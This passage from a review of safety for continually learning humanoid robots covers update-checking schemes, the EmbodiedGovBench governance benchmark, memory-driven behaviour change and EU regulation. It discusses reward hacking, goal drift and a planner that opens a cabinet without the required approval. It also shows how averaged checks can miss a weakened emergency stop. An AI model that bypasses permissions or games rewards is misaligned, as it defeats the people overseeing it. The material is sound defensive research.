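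None of the robot studies described here measured how quickly a supervisor reacts after hours without a failure. Jiang and colleagues' method would suit such a test. Researchers could show everyone the same recorded failure after ten minutes, one hour or four hours of smooth operation, and compare how many people missed it and how long the others took to respond.

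## How updates are checked before robots receive them

A supervisor who watches a robot judges its movements as they happen. Someone who approves an update has to judge a whole checkpoint in advance, including how it will act in situations that nobody has seen yet. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the update, not the single action, as the thing to approve. They describe a humanoid robot by five parts:

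s = (policy, perception, memory, workflow, body).

The workflow is how the robot divides a job into steps. The body is the software's record of the robot's joints, sensors and wear. All five parts stay fixed while the robot acts. A slower process, over hours to months, replaces s with a new version, which a person or a program can inspect before the robot uses it.

### Freezing a policy or letting it keep learning

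A developer who freezes a policy before release knows that the robot runs exactly what the engineers tested. This reasoning comes from functional safety, the engineering tradition of preventing harm from failing hardware and faulty software. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers in this tradition search a design for hazards and assign an integrity level to each safety function. Standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 10218 set out the procedure. The evidence applies only to the version tested, so if the policy changes, the engineers have to repeat the tests or explain why the change can't matter.

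Practitioners may be open to updates. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel of automotive, robotics and safety specialists who considered controls on retraining as important as a model's measured performance. They observed that regulators and business customers increasingly ask how companies control updates and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

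Nguyen and colleagues expect humanoids to operate for years while homes, tasks and the robots themselves change, so without continued learning, a policy that suited the first day gradually becomes less suitable. Most robots also discard recordings that could help them improve. A single humanoid relies on so many learned models, including those for walking, seeing and planning, that updating them all by hand is impractical.

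Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, want robots that can revise their memory, their goals, their predictions about the world, their picture of their own bodies and the design of their models, and eventually their hardware. They argue that nobody can list in advance everything a robot will meet in an open environment, and that models built for one fixed body fail when the body differs. They present such robots as a vision and acknowledge that no existing system achieves all of it. They list goal drift and unsafe self-chosen tasks among the obstacles.

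A robot's gripper wears out even if its software is frozen, so after a year the policy is running on hardware that has changed since it was tested. Developers can adapt the robot to wear and other changes without updating its policy while it works, by retraining on its recordings and releasing a tested checkpoint every few weeks. In the TIDE experiments, keeping the policy fixed during a session reduced final performance only slightly. Slower releases also give people time to check each update, which helps only if they know what to check for.

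### A proposed scheme, applied to one towel update

Suppose a laundry robot folds hand towels well but drops thick bath towels. Its developers collect 500 new attempts with corrections and train a candidate checkpoint. The numbers in this example are invented. Nguyen and colleagues propose four checks for the candidate, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources, and a fifth layer in which humans control the whole process.

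The first check limits how far one update may move the robot from its current behaviour, so that a harmful change stays small enough to detect and reverse. The developers could run 10,000 recorded moments through both checkpoints and reject the candidate if its planned gripper positions differ from the old ones by more than a centimetre on average. But a large change in a rare situation may barely affect the average. If 100 of those moments show a hand near the towel, and the candidate's planned gripper position is 20 centimetres from the old one in each, the average rises by only 0.2 centimetres.

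Nguyen and colleagues would also tighten the limit when the robot's predictions are uncertain. In their example, a robot has a new gripper, but its world model, a learned program that predicts the results of actions, covers only the old one. The robot may make only small corrections to its grasp, with another check after a few attempts. As it gathers experience with the new gripper, it may make larger corrections.

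Next, the candidate folds towels in a simulator or a world model. This is safer than a trial on the robot, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the check is only as reliable as the model used. If the simulated bath towel is lighter than a real wet one, a grip that is too weak will pass. The problem grows as the robot ages, because the model still describes a newer machine. A learned model may also make a confident prediction error without any visible failure, so the mistake can reach the robot unnoticed.

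The third check protects safety skills. Catastrophic forgetting, which led the Pong learner to try the forbidden zone again, could also remove a behaviour that a robot rarely uses but badly needs. The laundry robot's protected skills might include releasing a snagged towel and stopping when a hand comes near. If no hand appears in the 500 new attempts, training could make the robot less reliable at stopping even as its folding improves. Nguyen and colleagues propose a rule, which they call monotonicity, that an update must not make any protected skill worse. They know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces it.

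Their measure of forgetting helps to show what enforcement would involve. For K skills, it is

φ = (1/K) · Σₖ (best past score on skill k − current score on skill k).

Each protected skill needs its own limit. If a robot has ten skills and its success at stopping for a hand falls from 99% to 79% while the other nine stay at their best level, the average loss is only 2 percentage points. The check also needs to compare each new score with the best past score, not just the previous week's. If a score falls by half a point with each of 40 weekly updates, it falls 20 points in total, but a weekly comparison that allows a one-point drop would approve every update.

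Small drops in a robot's success rate take many tests to detect. Reliably detecting a fall from 99% to 97% would take about 770 tests of each checkpoint, or more than six hours at 30 seconds a test. A developer could run many of these tests in simulation, but the result would again depend on the simulator.

The rule must also be a fixed limit rather than one penalty among others. Nguyen and colleagues score a robot's progress as its useful work minus two penalties, one for changing faster than anyone can verify and one for losing old abilities. An update that adds 30 points of useful work and incurs penalties of 5 and 10 still gains 15 points. An update that lets a robot fold enough extra towels could therefore score well even if it weakened the emergency stop. Their framework prevents this by also requiring the robot to stay within a safe region, whatever its score.

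The fourth check compares the candidate with what the operator wants. The laundry's customers may expect towels folded in thirds, but the candidate has learned that folding in half is faster. Nguyen and colleagues consider this check especially important when a robot generates its own rewards, because a person may never have looked at them. They prefer rewards written as program code, which people can read and compare line by line. They describe Eureka, a system in which a language model wrote reward code that outperformed experts' rewards on 83% of tasks, but high performance doesn't rule out reward hacking. A reward model could automate the comparison, but it might make the same kind of error as the reward model that accepted the wrong drawer.

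Nguyen and colleagues call the last layer the human envelope. It lets people pause learning, restore a version known to work, and block all updates to parts of the robot, such as a hard safety rule. This is the only layer that still applies once the robot has the new version. If the laundry robot starts dropping towels on Monday, staff can restore Friday's checkpoint.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint may not fully undo a faulty update. Recordings made under the faulty version could remain in the training pool and affect the next update. The earlier checkpoint may also suit the robot badly if somebody has since replaced its gripper. The developers would therefore need to keep track of which checkpoint the robot was running during each recording and which hardware each checkpoint was trained for.

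Nguyen and colleagues assembled the scheme from separate lines of research and report no trial of all five layers together. Some parts have been tried on their own. A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles with safety limits built into its training. This is evidence that a robot can learn within limits, but it doesn't show that a limit on update size would catch a bad checkpoint. ShieldAgent, a program that checks the actions of other AI agents against written safety policies, reached 90.1% recall, so it missed about a tenth of what it should have caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a version that would check proposed updates to a humanoid, but this version is still only an idea.

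SafeFall, a last physical defence, predicts when a humanoid is about to fall and switches to a policy that protects the robot's vulnerable parts. Researchers tested it by pulling a full-size humanoid over with ropes. It can reduce the damage from a bad update, but it doesn't help decide whether to accept one.

### A benchmark for upgrades and overrides

Even a good update can cause trouble if the robot carries on with a plan made under the old version. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, test for this among other things. Their benchmark measures whether people can keep a robot within its rules, in addition to whether it finishes the job. It has seven areas:

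- unauthorised use of abilities
- response to worsening conditions
- recovery from failures
- whether rules still hold in a new setting
- safety after upgrades
- response to human overrides
- completeness of records

In one worked example, a robot can't find a mug and considers looking in a cabinet that it may open only with a supervisor's approval. One planner opens the cabinet without approval. Another asks first and gets approval after 1.2 seconds. Both deliver the mug, so they would score the same on success rate.

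The experiment used simulated homes, with 25 scenarios for each of five kinds of problem. In the upgrade scenarios, one of the robot's abilities changed version, changed permissions or went out of use during a task. The robot had to notice the change, check the rest of its plan and either continue or refuse.

Qin and colleagues compared four planners. The first chooses actions it rates as feasible, the second considers only the chance of completing the task, and the third writes short programs that combine the robot's abilities. The fourth has explicit checks for permissions, versions and overrides. The last two columns cover all 125 scenarios.

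| Planner | Upgrades noticed | Permission violations after upgrades | Overrides noticed | Tasks completed | Overall governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 68% | 28% | 0% | 89.6% | 0.72 |
| Task only | 40% | 50% | 0% | 89.6% | 0.58 |
| Program-writing | 40% | 47% | 56% | 88.0% | 0.64 |
| Explicit checks | 100% | 0% | 100% | 69.6% | 0.94 |

The first three planners completed almost the same share of tasks, although their governance scores differed considerably. The planner with explicit checks followed the rules best, but its completion rate was about 20 percentage points lower. It may have been right to refuse some of the tasks it did not complete. It noticed every upgrade but scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plan, and the other three scored zero.

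Part of the result follows from how Qin and colleagues built the planners. The fourth had a version checker, while the first two had no way to detect an override. The researchers also wrote the rules that defined a correct response. Two of the planners were simplified imitations of published systems. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that high scores predict fewer problems in real use.

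For learning robots, the bigger limitation is that none of the upgrades involved a retrained policy. A robot that handles towels could get a full score for noticing a new checkpoint and checking its permissions, even if the new checkpoint made it drop every bath towel. The benchmark therefore complements tests of the checkpoint itself.

### Behaviour that changes while the weights stay fixed

All the checks so far start when somebody proposes an update. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, describe a robot that can change its behaviour without one. They add a memory to a VLA so that the policy chooses its next movements from

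π(movements | current observation, instruction, history),

where the history contains what the robot observed and did earlier, what reward it received and where each attempt ended. The policy's parameters, also called weights, stay fixed. Only the history grows.

Before release, the researchers teach the robot to use this history by training it on sequences of attempts that run from poor to good, so it learns how behaviour tends to improve after feedback. For a task of placing fruit in a bowl or on a plate, they recorded the starting policy acting alone, then with a person correcting the first third of each attempt, then the first two thirds, and finally the whole attempt.

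The researchers ran the fruit task 45 times on the real robot, with four successive attempts each time. The rates below combine their results for apples, starfruit and grapes.

| | Original VLA | First attempt | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 47% | 42% | 49% | 60% | 62% |

With the memory, the robot did slightly worse than the original VLA at first, when it had no history, and better by the third attempt. With only 45 runs, chance could explain much of the difference. The simulated tests are larger, with 128 varied scenes for each of 12 tasks. The average success rate in simulation was 50.9% for the original VLA and 63.4% with the memory. On the six tasks left out of the memory's training, it rose from 53.3% to 60.6%.

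An inspector who compared only the weights before the first attempt and after the fourth would find no change. A test could also be misleading, because the result would depend on how much history the robot had when the test began. Developers would have to specify the memory along with the checkpoint to know what they are approving.

The memory can also store a supervisor's mistakes. In another experiment, the robot had to put a power adapter on one of two plates, but the instruction didn't specify which. The robot could learn the right plate only from the reward after each attempt, and it succeeded more often once it had received that feedback. If a supervisor had rewarded the wrong plate, the robot would presumably have learned to prefer it, with no training run for anyone to review.

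Shi and colleagues also showed that a history can help when a robot repeats a task from a different starting arrangement. In simulation, loading an earlier history raised initial success from about 55% to 70% for adjusting a bottle, and from about 65% to 85% for placing a cup. Copying a history from one robot to another might therefore work much like installing an update, although the researchers didn't test transfer between robots.

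Erasing a robot's memory to undo a change can do harm. In a simpler simulated version of the system, success stayed near zero when the researchers cleared the history. A developer would do better to save versions of the memory that have passed a test and restore one of those. The scheme by Nguyen and colleagues can accommodate this, because memory is one of the five parts of the robot that an update may change. They also cite a study in which software agents gradually became less safe as they accumulated memories they had generated themselves. The VLRLA trials measured success at tasks, so they don't show whether a robot's protected skills could worsen in the same way.

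### What EU law requires

The schemes and benchmarks above are voluntary. Two EU regulations contain binding rules for machines that keep learning, but as of October 2026 the relevant duties don't yet apply.

The main duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, as a robot tutor that evaluates pupils' learning could be. Others are high-risk because they are a product, or part of a product's safety equipment, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The Act doesn't classify autonomous robots in general as high-risk, although Qin and colleagues write that it does, so a towel-folding policy isn't high-risk merely because it controls a robot.

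Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, watch for signs of trouble, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article also mentions the danger of relying too much on the system. It doesn't require a person to approve each new checkpoint.

Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a high-risk robot kept only its successful attempts for training, as TIDE does, its developer would have to counter the resulting bias towards easy situations.

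A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those covered through product law. The 2024 text included machinery among those products, but manufacturers should check whether the amended Act still applies to machinery directly.

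The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers robots generally, including industrial arms and many service robots. It excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories and some household appliances covered by other product laws. Whether it applies to a home humanoid therefore needs checking case by case.

Annex III of the Regulation sets rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must also allow data about its safety decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

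Annex I requires an outside body to assess any self-evolving system based on machine learning that performs a safety function. This could include a learned detector that stops the arm when it detects a hand, but would not normally include a policy that only folds towels. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a detector that the manufacturer retrains in-house and installs as a frozen file.

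Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after every round of training. The AI Act requires one after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count. The Machinery Regulation also exempts changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. Other changes count only if they create a new hazard or increase a risk in a way that calls for certain additional protective measures.

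The table applies these definitions to a towel robot. The AI Act column assumes that the system in question is high-risk.

| Change | New assessment under the AI Act? | New assessment under the Machinery Regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on bath towels, within limits documented at the start | No | No |
| Unplanned retraining of the detector that stops the arm | Yes, if it affects compliance | Yes, if the added risk calls for new protective measures |
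| Unplanned training to use a hot iron | Probably, because the purpose changes | Probably, if the iron makes new guards necessary |

A manufacturer therefore has a reason to decide before release which kinds of update it expects and what limits to place on them. The limits could include a maximum size of change and a list of protected skills, but the regulations set no figure for either. Nguyen and colleagues add that existing robot-safety standards give no clear way to recertify a machine whose behaviour changes after release, and that no agreed method exists for auditing such a change. The manufacturer would still have to justify how many tests are enough for the retrained hand detector.
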